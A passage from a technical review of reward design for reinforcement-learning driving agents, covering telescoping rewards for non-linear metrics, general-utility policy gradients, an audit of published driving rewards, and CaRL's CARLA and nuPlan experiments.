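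Nägele and colleagues prove that the expected return in the enlarged problem equals the expected value of f for every policy. Each original trajectory corresponds to exactly one trajectory in the enlarged problem, which has the same probability and whose per-step rewards telescope to f. The new reward therefore preserves the ordering of all policies, including bad ones, and any standard algorithm can use it.

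A two-step example shows why the memory matters. The agent first receives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The metric is the smaller of the two rewards. After a 1, the agent should gamble, which gives an expected minimum of 0.7 instead of 0. After a −1, it should take the certain 0, because the gamble can only lower the minimum. An agent that remembers the first reward averages −0.15. An earlier method without the memory always takes the 0 and averages −0.5. Most of that gap is due to the method rather than the lack of memory, because an agent with no memory that always gambled would average −0.2.

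A sufficient memory always exists because h can list every reward so far, but that list grows with the length of the episode. The memory stays small if f depends on a fixed number of running sums, products, maxima or minima. The CARLA score meets this condition with R and S. A metric based on median speed would not, because any earlier speed might still become the median.

Nägele and colleagues start from a single reward, but CARLA's score combines two quantities. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) handles several objectives. It includes the accumulated total of each objective in the state and sets the reward to F(totals after the step) − F(totals before it), where F combines the totals into a score. For CARLA, the objectives are progress, R, and infraction coefficients, S, and F(R, S) = R / (1 + S). If F is linear, the totals cancel out of the reward, so the memory is unnecessary.

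In some cases an agent can choose the best action without knowing even its totals so far. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) recounts an older result on agents that maximise the expected value of an increasing function of their total reward. Such an agent can ignore its past only if the function is linear or exponential. With an exponential function, past rewards multiply the value of every possible future by the same factor, so the ranking of those futures stays the same. CARLA's older penalty worked similarly. Each vehicle collision took away 40% of the remaining score, so past collisions never changed which continuation was best. Under the current formula, the first vehicle collision takes away 41% of the remaining score and the third only 23%. The metric therefore gives a car less incentive to drive carefully after two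 crashes, and a reward that matches the metric exactly reproduces this effect.

Lepel and Barakat also prove that, for any objective that depends only on the probability distribution of the total reward, a policy that uses the current state, the time step and the accumulated reward can do as well as one that uses the full history. One such objective comes from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model in which people give too much weight to rare events. Under that model, the best policy may have to choose some actions randomly, which is never necessary when the objective is an expected score.

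### What the memory costs

The agent has to learn what to do for each combination of situation and past record, which takes more data. Kim and colleagues measured this on a five-by-five grid, small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. Thirty random trajectories covered 24% to 32% of the attainable combinations of position, time and accumulated rewards. They then paired each recorded step with every reward total attainable at that time and recalculated the step's reward, which is valid because the totals don't affect how the agent moves. Coverage rose to between 74% and 79%, and performance improved by 0.086 on average, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the best policy 1. A driving team could reuse a lane change from a clean drive in the same way, as an example of a lane change after a collision.

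The agent also has to track its own infractions. CARLA bans entrants from using privileged simulator information, so during evaluation the agent has to infer from its cameras and motion sensors whether it has hit something or run a red light. In training, the critic can read the infraction total directly.

Discounting causes a more serious problem, because discounted payments no longer telescope. Nägele and colleagues work out only the undiscounted case and call the generalisation straightforward, but for a metric that doesn't discount, the result is a different objective. With a discount factor γ, the return over T steps becomes

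γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ_T₋₁)

This is a weighted average of the score at every moment of the drive, and most of the weight is on the beginning. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the final score has a weight of about 0.004%.

Suppose a car covers one metre per step on a 1,000-metre route, and a vehicle collision anywhere on the route lowers the final score by 41.2 points, provided the car finishes. At the start line the score is still zero, so a collision there brings no immediate penalty and only lowers the reward for each later metre. Discounting reduces the total loss to about 4 points. For the same collision at 80% of the route, the discounted loss counted from the moment of impact is about 36 points. An agent trained this way has much less reason to be careful at the start. Potential-based shaping uses a slightly different difference, γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ. If this were the entire reward,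 the return would be γᵀ times the final score, which favours short drives.

Training without discounting removes the distortion, but the critic must then predict the outcome of the whole remaining drive. Giving the complete score at the end would also be exact, but the agent would get no feedback until then. The telescoping reward provides feedback earlier, as Kim and colleagues point out, though how much earlier depends on the metric. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to maximize the quality of the best solution found at any point in an episode. On episodes of many hundreds of steps, learning was slow at first because the agents mostly made their solutions worse, so nearly every reward was zero.

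The exact reward worked well in Nägele and colleagues' simulated lunar lander, where penalising the highest speed gave a consistently better trade-off than penalising the squared speed at every step. The results for share trading were mixed. Training directly on the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean return by its standard deviation, gave an average ratio of 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for an approximate per-step reward. This improvement did not carry over to the test years, when training on the Sharpe ratio scored 0.51 and the approximate reward scored 0.53.

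### Weights that are right only near the current policy

Memory does not repair the mismatch when the metric multiplies averages over many drives, because no reward computed from single drives can rank the coin-flip mixture above both of the policies it mixes. A designer can still find a reward that agrees with the metric for small changes to the current policy.

Let x be the share of drives that succeed and y = 1 − b the average share of the permitted time that the car saves. The metric is xy. If training changes x by Δx and y by Δy, the metric changes by

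yΔx + xΔy + ΔxΔy

The last term is negligible when both changes are small, so near the current policy the metric is approximately a weighted sum, with weight y on success and x on saved time. These weights are the partial derivatives of xy.

The risky policy from the coin-flip example succeeds on half its drives and uses 20% of the available time, so the weights are 0.8 on success and 0.5 on time. At the safe policy, which always succeeds and uses 60% of the available time, they are 0.4 and 1.0. One percentage point of success is therefore worth 1.6 percentage points of time at the risky policy, but only 0.4 at the safe one. The designer can turn the first pair of weights into an ordinary reward by giving 0.8 for a successful arrival and subtracting a small amount at every step, so that a drive using the full time loses 0.5.

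If the risky policy gains one percentage point in success and loses one in saved time, the weighted sum predicts an improvement of 0.0030, and the true improvement is 0.0029. For a full switch from the risky policy to the safe one, it predicts a gain of 0.2, although both policies have the same score.

A trainer who optimises each reward fully before updating the weights can therefore keep switching between the two policies. The weights calculated at the risky policy give it 0.8 and the safe policy 1.0, so training moves to the safe policy. The weights calculated there give the safe policy 0.8 and the risky one 1.0, so training moves back. Taking smaller steps avoids this, as does calculating the weights from the average of all the policies so far. At the coin-flip mixture, the weights are 0.6 and 0.75, and all three policies get 0.9. No fixed reward can score the mixture higher than both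 the other policies.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent multi-objective methods still rely on weighted sums, even when they look quite different. The paper notes that in discounted problems the set of attainable average returns is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The best policy under a smooth metric is therefore also optimal, perhaps tied with others, for some fixed set of weights, namely the metric's derivatives at that policy's average returns. But the designer can't calculate those weights without already knowing the policy's averages.

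### Recomputing the weights during training

Research on general-utility reinforcement learning develops this idea into a training method. The metric may be any smooth function of the occupancy measure, the vector of visit counts from the proofs about weighted sums. For a non-linear function, the derivative with respect to each visit count serves as the reward for that state and action. Researchers call it a pseudo-reward because it depends on the current policy. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) derives a gradient formula for such metrics, which is the usual formula with the pseudo-reward in place of the reward.

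For a metric that combines a few averages, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of drives with the current policy and estimate the averages.
2. Calculate the derivatives of the metric at those averages and use them as weights.
3. Take a small policy-gradient step on the weighted sum of the objectives.

The next round starts with new drives and new weights. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the gradient using a weighted combination of advantage estimates, one for each objective. This form suggests using a separate critic for each objective. If the weights change but the policy stays the same, the critic for time remains valid, whereas a single critic trained on the weighted sum would be out of date.

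Whether this process reaches the best policy depends on whether the metric is a concave function of the visit counts. A concave function never lies below the straight line between two points on its graph, so a mixture of two policies scores at least the average of their scores. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, proved that gradient ascent then reaches the global optimum, even though the metric is not a concave function of the policy itself. Mixing a little of the best policy into the current one moves the visit counts a short way along a straight line, and concavity guarantees that the metric rises along that line. Some single policy produces the new counts, so a small change can improve any policy that is not already the best, and training cannot get stuck at a lower peak. They also show that the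 remaining error after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t, or exponentially if the metric is strongly concave. Their proof assumes that the policy can set the action probabilities in each state separately, which a neural network can't do.

Estimating the weights introduces another error. In a small batch, the estimated success rate will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and these errors do not cancel when the derivative is non-linear. If the derivative is 1/x, underestimating x has a larger effect than overestimating it by the same amount. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) proved that the gradient estimate is biased but that the method still converges globally. However, the method needed many samples. According to Ganesh and Aggarwal, earlier policy-gradient methods needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples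 to get within ε of the best value, so halving the error took sixteen times as much data. They reduce this to 1/ε², as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

They do this by choosing the batch size at random. With probability ½ the batch has 2 drives, with probability ¼ it has 4, and so on up to a maximum. The algorithm calculates the derivatives from the whole batch and from half of it, then divides the difference by the probability of drawing that batch size. On average, these differences telescope to the estimate from the largest batch, although most batches are small. If the metric is smooth enough, the bias is already small and this correction is unnecessary. The product xy is simpler because its derivatives are themselves averages, so using separate batches for the weights and the gradient makes the estimate unbiased.

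### Products, logarithms and added terms

The product xy is not concave. A policy with x = y = 0.2 scores 0.04 and one with x = y = 0.8 scores 0.64, but an equal mixture of them scores 0.25, below their average of 0.34. The logarithm of the product, log x + log y, is concave. Taking the logarithm of the finished metric does not change the ranking of policies, so a trainer can maximise the logarithm instead. The weights are then 1/x and 1/y, which at the risky policy are 2 and 1.25. Their ratio of 1.6 is the same as before, so the training step differs only in size.

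The logarithm causes problems near zero, however. An untrained car that never finishes a route has x = 0, so the weight 1/x is infinite. Ganesh and Aggarwal's conditions require every average to stay above some positive number. Kim and colleagues replace the logarithm below a threshold with a parabola that has the same value and slope at the threshold. The plain product avoids infinite weights but also gives such a car little help. When x = 0, the weight on time is zero, and the car never experiences the success it is supposed to make more frequent.

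The full DAI metric adds terms for distance and lane position to the product, so taking its logarithm does not split it into a sum of logarithms. No other rescaling that preserves the ranking of policies makes the metric concave either. Suppose one policy succeeds on 20% of its drives, uses 75% of the time and covers 90% of the distance, while another succeeds on 60%, uses 50% of the time and covers 70% of the distance. Leaving out the lane term, the first scores 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.47 and the second scores 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.47, but an equal mixture of the two scores 0.46. A concave metric would rank the mixture at least as high as the two policies.

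The guarantees are much weaker when the metric is not concave. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that training still approaches a stationary point, where no small change brings an improvement in proportion to its size, but this point may be only a local optimum. For concave metrics, the paper proves a global guarantee if the algorithm can approximate the visit counts well.

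CARLA's score does not have this difficulty, even though R / (1 + S) is not concave in R and S, because the average score is a linear function of the visit counts when the state includes the totals. Kim and colleagues point out more generally that only the function applied after averaging has to be concave, and that the function applied to each trajectory can have any shape.

The newest guarantees go beyond small tables of states but add other conditions. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* covers environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features. To get within ε of the optimum, plus an error that depends on the class of policies, its algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ trajectories if each update uses fresh ones, and 1/ε² if it reuses old ones. It outputs a mixture that picks at random from all the policies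 generated in training. The theory also assumes that the pseudo-reward for a state and action depends only on how often the agent visits that pair, or on a limited number of pairs if weaker bounds are acceptable. The DAI product fits this assumption poorly, because the correct pseudo-reward for a success depends on the average time over all drives.

### Metrics that need both repairs

Memory repairs the mismatch under expected scalarised returns, which score each trajectory, while changing the weights repairs it under scalarised expected returns, which score the average returns. Kim and colleagues compare the two criteria in a small example where an agent chooses among returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) on two objectives. The utility is the sum of the logarithms, which ranks outcomes by the product of the two returns. If each trajectory counts separately, the best choice is (4, 4), with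 a product of 16, although no weighted sum ever favours it. If only the averages count, the agent should choose (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally often, which gives average returns of (5, 5) and a product of 25.

The example also shows the effect of memory. If the agent already has (2, 0) when it chooses, the possible totals are (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products of 11, 24 and 27. The third choice is now the best under the trajectory criterion.

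Kim and colleagues found the same difference in a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Under the trajectory criterion, the taxi served both groups in every episode. Under the averaging criterion, it served only one group per episode, and the group varied between episodes. After three trips for the first group, the taxi trained on the trajectory criterion switched to the second group, while the taxi trained on the averaging criterion kept serving the first.

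*AETDICE* mainly adds a way to train on both levels together. The objective is G(E[F(R)]), where F acts on the totals of each trajectory, E averages over trajectories and G combines the averages. The telescoping reward handles F, and optimisation over visit counts handles G if G is concave. The DAI product has this form. F turns each drive into a success or failure and a time, and G multiplies the averages. If a drive continues after a critical infraction, the state has to record the infraction, and the trainer still has to update the weights. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that neither level alone can express every property of a distribution. The combined form can express more of them, including the variance, which is a function of the averages of the return and its square. But a penalty on the variance is not concave in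 those two averages, so the guarantees for *AETDICE* do not apply to it.

One of Kim and colleagues' tests resembles a driving metric. They trained a simulated two-legged walker on forward speed relative to effort, both measured over the whole episode. At a setting that emphasised saving effort, the walker adopted a crouching gait and fell over in 21.3% of episodes. Adding a term for staying upright, also non-linear in the episode's total, reduced this to 1.7%. The original reward expressed its metric exactly and the agent learned from it, but the metric left out staying upright, which the designers also wanted.

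Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need non-linear functions at three levels at once. In their example, three employees take turns at tasks involving a toxic substance. A high dose in one day is dangerous, as is a high total over a month or a high average over many months, and each danger rises non-linearly with the dose. Optimising for one of these dangers leads to different work schedules from optimising for all three, and Mertens and colleagues see a gap in the available methods. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because the danger from a single day's dose depends only on that day. A designer could add that danger as another objective and use G(E[F(R)]) for the other two, if G is concave. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a different gap by allowing for uncertainty about the utility function itself, such as the right weight for safety.

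These methods have had little testing at the scale of a driving system. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes deep reinforcement learning for non-linear utilities as largely unexplored, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) notes that researchers have not extensively tested how the algorithms scale to high-dimensional problems. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on 100 objectives and beat straightforward imitation of the recorded data by 28% when G was linear and 17% when it was logarithmic. But all 100 objectives were functions of the same two rewards, so the test was easier than the number of objectives suggests.

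## Audits and tests of hand-written driving rewards

Engineers who train driving agents usually choose a few quantities, such as speed, collisions and distance from the centre of the lane, multiply each by a fixed weight and add them up at every step. They seldom use running totals or changing weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how well such rewards match ordinary judgements about driving. They collected 19 publications, including every paper on the subject they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other nine research teams for the missing details.

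They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 publications use shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely shows that it is safe |
| Preference order | a crash with a higher return than staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
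| Risk tolerance | how often a car may crash before staying parked is better | all 9 too lenient |
| Loopholes | bad habits that the reward encourages | one mild case |
| Missing attributes | outcomes that the reward ignores | no count |
| Redundant attributes | outcomes that the reward counts twice | no count |
| Trial and error | weights adjusted until the agent drives well | all 8 teams that described their process |
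| Incomplete description | details missing from the publication | 9 of 10 |

### Rewards for a style of driving

Reward shaping means adding rewards that hint at good behaviour. Designers use it because an untrained car almost never reaches its destination, so a reward for arriving gives it little to learn from. In the 13 publications, designers rewarded cars for overtaking, steering straight, staying in the centre of the lane or keeping their distance from other vehicles. These habits are usually good but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. The mild loophole in the table comes from a racing game, where the designers noticed that their cars missed the best line through bends partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Shaping can also speed up learning while lowering the best result the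 agent can reach, and a designer may notice only the faster learning.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found similar problems in other driving rewards. Many designers measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn the progress reward while driving away from its destination. A fixed collision penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Nine of the publications they reviewed leave out comfort.

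Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a safe form of shaping in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, as a rough estimate of how promising that state is. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives its true reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the distance covered along the route and γ is 1. A car that advances from 100 metres to 140 receives 40 points, and loses them if it circles back to 100. A simple bonus for forward movement would reward the car for every lap. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, all the potentials over a whole episode cancel except the one at the start, as in the telescoping reward for the CARLA score. The shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

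The condition on final states matters for driving. If the car crashes after 500 metres and the episode ends, its potential falls from 500 to zero, which cancels all the shaping reward for progress. The same happens when the car arrives, so the true reward must include a reward for arriving. The designer must therefore specify the true reward separately, and potential-based shaping will preserve any faults in it. Of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

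### A crash halfway or a parked car

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone concerned would choose the parked car. They could estimate both undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crashing car had the higher return under seven of them. One of those seven is for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues do not hold to real safety standards. The table shows five of the nine rewards.

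| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, a CARLA agent from 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Toromanoff and others' CARLA agent, 2020 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Isele and others' agent for crossing junctions, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, an agent for crowded streets, 2019 | −120 | about −2,342 | −31.4 |

CARLA's original reward gives one point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed. It deducts up to 2 points each for driving on the pavement and in the opposite lane. It also deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that covers half of a one-kilometre route, reaches 60 km/h and crashes in the opposite lane gets 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points.

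Penalties for delay can have a similar effect. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that when an obstacle blocks the road, a car may earn a higher reward by hitting it than by waiting. One of the rewards in the audit, from a 2019 paper on driving through a roundabout, deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting ten seconds loses as many points as crashing.

Some performance metrics fail the same check. On CARLA's current driving score, a parked car gets 0, while a car that hits another vehicle halfway along its route and stops there gets 50 / 1.7 = 29.4. The DAI metric, with the weights that Qian and colleagues chose, also ranks the crash higher, at 0.35 against 0.10, if both cars are centred in their lanes. A reward that reproduced either metric exactly would have the same fault. PDMS ranks the two correctly, since a car that starts at rest and stays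 there gets (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.58 and an at-fault crash with another vehicle gets 0.

### How much crash risk a reward tolerates

Isele's reward and LeTS-Drive's put the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues tested these two for their tolerance of risk. They calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked had the higher expected return. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the two options are equal when

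return(parked) = p · return(arrival) + (1 − p) · return(crash)

Isele's agent has to cross a junction. Its reward deducts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. If p is the probability of crossing successfully, trying to cross and waiting have the same expected return when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9 = 0.835. The reward therefore favors trying to cross even if the car crashes on up to about one attempt in six.

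Knox and colleagues convert this probability into distance. At 0.835, the car makes 5.06 successful crossings for every crash, and the crash comes halfway through another. Each crossing is about 20 metres, so the car travels 5.56 × 0.02 = 0.11 km per collision. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes every 110 metres. With the 60-second limit that Isele used for junctions with a blocked view, the penalty for waiting would be 3 points instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 50 metres.

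LeTS-Drive's reward is the strictest of the nine because its collision penalty rises with the square of the car's speed, but it still tolerates a collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 drive about 2,000 times as far between crashes. (Their appendix lists a return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that yields 1.02 km.)

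Requiring even 2,000 km between collisions would take an extreme collision penalty. Under Isele's reward, each safe crossing is worth 1.8 points more than waiting. One crash would have to offset 100,000 safe crossings, which requires a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. An agent that crashes often during training would then correctly learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

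PDMS has the same problem, even though a crash scores lower than a stationary car. If a perfect plan scores 1, a crash 0 and a stationary car 0.58, a planner that crashes in four scenes out of ten and drives perfectly in the other six averages 0.6, which is higher than the stationary car's score.

### What the formulas leave open

This kind of audit can show which of two drives has the higher return, but not how a trained policy will behave. All the rewards in the table rank a safe arrival highest, so an agent that has learned to arrive safely gains nothing by crashing. The faulty comparisons affect agents that have not yet learned this or that face a situation they cannot handle. Most of the eight papers with shaping evaluated their agents on other metrics and did not report the return, so if one of those agents crashes often, readers cannot tell whether the reward encouraged crashing or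 training failed to maximise the reward.

Tuning a reward by trial and error makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had trained an agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward's weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied. The resulting weights may suit only that algorithm, simulator and length of training. If the team then compares several algorithms on the finished reward, the one it used for tuning has an advantage. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money, so that a designer could add up the terms without inventing weights. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues have not built such a reward, and they point out that a sum may be the wrong form, for instance if a drive counts as a success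 only when the car arrives without colliding.

They also find that progress is harder to measure than it seems. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, yet they would much prefer the second. CARLA's driving score gives both an average of 50.

### A reward that multiplies within each step

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a typical sum of terms and on a simpler reward of their own. The sum came from Roach, a widely used CARLA agent from 2021. Its hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and heading at every moment, and the agent receives more reward the closer it stays to them. The audit includes an early example of this design, Toromanoff's reward.

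Jaeger and colleagues' reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ × (product of the penalty factors) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step. The penalty factors are between 0 and 1:

- Speeding lowers its factor steadily, reaching 0 at 8 km/h over the limit.
- Drifting away from the lane's centre lowers its factor to 0 at the lane marking, except at junctions.
- Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes gives a factor of 0.
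- Getting too close to a collision gives a factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.
- Uncomfortable acceleration, jerk or turning can reduce the reward by up to half, also for 500 steps.

The episode ends if the car collides, runs a red light or stop sign, leaves the road, strays more than 30 metres from the route or stands still for over 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 otherwise.

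A route is worth at most 100 points, however long the drive takes. On a one-kilometre route, a car that covers half a metre in a step earns 0.05 points. This falls to 0.025 if the car is driving 4 km/h over the speed limit, and to 0.0125 if it has also come too close to another vehicle in the past 50 seconds.

The multiplication takes place within a step, so, unlike in the driving score, an infraction does not lower the value of progress the car has already made. The reward still needs some memory because the 50-second penalties depend on earlier events. In their final version, Jaeger and colleagues give the time remaining on these penalties to the critic but not to the policy.

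### What happened in training

Jaeger and colleagues tested the rewards on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes of one to two kilometres. Each route has between 5 and 21 dangerous situations of seven types. The agents received the true positions of roads, vehicles and pedestrians, so they did not have to recognise objects in camera images. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with PPO on both rewards, using five random seeds for each setting, and evaluated each agent three times.

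They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps PPO averages over for one update. The table gives the mean driving score and standard deviation across seeds.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed hints in Roach's reward helped at the usual size of 256, but at 1,024 the agents trained on it stayed still on many routes. Under Roach's reward, a stationary car still earns the full reward for position and heading and loses only the reward for speed, whereas the simple reward gives it nothing. By the end of training, the agents trained on Roach's reward at 1,024 had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

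Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches smooth out the random variation that might otherwise push an agent out of such a habit. Another possible explanation is that the agents had fewer updates. The team enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, so the agents got a quarter as many updates from the same number of samples. The agents trained on Roach's reward were still improving, and longer training might have helped them.

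The simple reward performs clearly better at a mini-batch size of 1,024, but when each reward uses its better mini-batch size, the difference is only four points, which is close to the uncertainty expected from five seeds. Scaling up training helped more. Large mini-batches let Jaeger and colleagues run many simulators in parallel. They increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples and the mini-batch size to 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The starting score was 31 instead of 38 because they had meanwhile given the agent a wider view of the road and removed the marked route outside junctions, which reduced collisions but caused more wrong turns. The final score is the average of three seeds.

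The final agent scored 42 points more than Roach did with its original training settings, but the reward accounts for only part of that gap. Changing PPO's settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 33, and the final agent also had a modified network, the wider view and 30 times as much data. Jaeger and colleagues did not report a run with Roach's reward at the largest scale. A hand-programmed driver with inside information about each dangerous situation scored 73, higher than their agent.

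The winning reward would fail Knox and colleagues' second check because it ranks a car that crashes halfway (50 − 1 = 49 points) above a parked car (0 points). Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that an untrained agent would not lose points by starting to drive. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of the points the agent could still have earned. At the final scale, this was enough to reduce collisions with vehicles to about a seventh of Roach's rate.

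### Why cars waited at green lights

Some agents trained on Roach's reward learned to stop at traffic lights and stay there when the light turned green. At a red light, the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the maximum reward at every step. Driving on earns no more and risks a collision. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that misses the green phase soon gets the maximum reward again.

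Suppose a traffic light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10. At each of 10 steps per second, the speed term gives 1 point for matching the desired speed, which is zero at red, and nothing for standing still at green. A car that never moves earns 500 of the 600 points available in each cycle. An agent that still crashes often may learn to stay still, because driving would add at most 100 points and risk a crash.

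Many of the agents eventually gave up this habit but still slowed down when approaching green lights. In one example, an agent slowed from 4 metres per second to 3 before a green light and accelerated to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that it was trying to catch the next red light. The simple reward removes this incentive because a car can collect the points for each part of the route only once.

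Roach's rules caused a different problem on multi-lane roads. A route planner decided in advance where the car should change lanes, and training episodes ended if the car moved more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. The agent therefore could not wait for a better gap further along, and often collided with vehicles in the lane it was entering.

### The same best drive but a different ranking

Jaeger and colleagues state that their reward has the same optimum as the driving score, but the match is not exact. A drive that completes the route without breaking any rule gets 100 on both. However, the reward adds penalties for speeding and discomfort, and omits the driving score's penalty for driving much slower than the surrounding traffic. Without discounting, a very slow but otherwise perfect drive would get the full reward but a lower driving score. Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting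 to encourage speed, but their agent still drove too slowly at times.

Two measures with the same optimum can still rank imperfect drives differently, as the proofs about policy orderings showed. Suppose one car hits another vehicle halfway along the route but, in the benchmark, continues to the end. A second car commits no infractions but takes a wrong turn after 55% of the route and gets no further. Under CARLA's current formula, the first car scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8 and the second scores 55, so the first ranks higher. In training, the collision ends the first car's episode with a reward of 49, while the second car gets 55, so the reward ranks the second car higher.

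A collision also affects the driving score and the reward differently. If a car would otherwise finish without infractions, hitting a vehicle lowers its driving score by 41.2 points wherever it happens. The undiscounted reward falls by 91 points if the collision comes after 10% of the route, but by only 3 points if it comes after 98%. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaeger and colleagues used, a car travelling at 5 metres per second on a one-kilometre route can expect about 5 discounted points from the road ahead, unless it is close to the end. A collision then lowers its discounted reward by about 6 points.

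These disagreements would matter less if the agents drove almost perfectly, but the driving score is only 64. The final agent's most common failures were missed motorway exits and crashes with cars that ran a red light and hit the agent from behind, which CARLA counts as the agent's fault. Reducing one of these failures while increasing the other could raise the reward but lower the driving score. If training episodes always end at a collision, the agent also never practises driving on afterwards, although the benchmark scores that part of the route.

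### Where adding the terms worked better

Jaeger and colleagues also trained agents on nuPlan, a simulator that starts from recordings of real traffic and simulates 15 seconds of driving. Its closed-loop score has the same structure as PDMS. The episode continues after the car completes its route, so the researchers added a small bonus for every step without a major infraction. Without the bonus, the agents drove aggressively because they had little reward left to lose after completing the route.

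The bonus makes up 60 of the 100 available points, which changes the result of the parked-car check. A car that stays still for 15 seconds gets 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the time gets about 50.

This agent scored 91.3 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. Jaeger and colleagues then trained another version whose reward added the terms for speeding, comfort and near-collisions to progress, using the weights from nuPlan's own score. It scored 93.9 and 93.1 in the same two tests. They had also doubled the training data to a billion samples, so the gain may not be due to the reward alone.

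In early experiments with the same added terms in CARLA, the agents performed worse because they could earn points for comfort and safety by standing still. In nuPlan, the car begins at the speed of the human driver in the recording, and replayed traffic may run into it if it stops. A sum of terms can therefore work well where the starting conditions discourage standing still. PPO may also matter, because it learns from rewards summed over many steps. Jaeger and colleagues expect that their simple reward could cause more trouble for algorithms that rely more on step-by-step predictions, but they did not test any such algorithms.

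### Evidence from 2026

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple and a complex reward, both sums, in a much faster simulator. The simple reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one adds terms such as comfort, lane position and speed, and its collision penalty is six times as large. Each agent trained for 100 billion steps using self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the scene.

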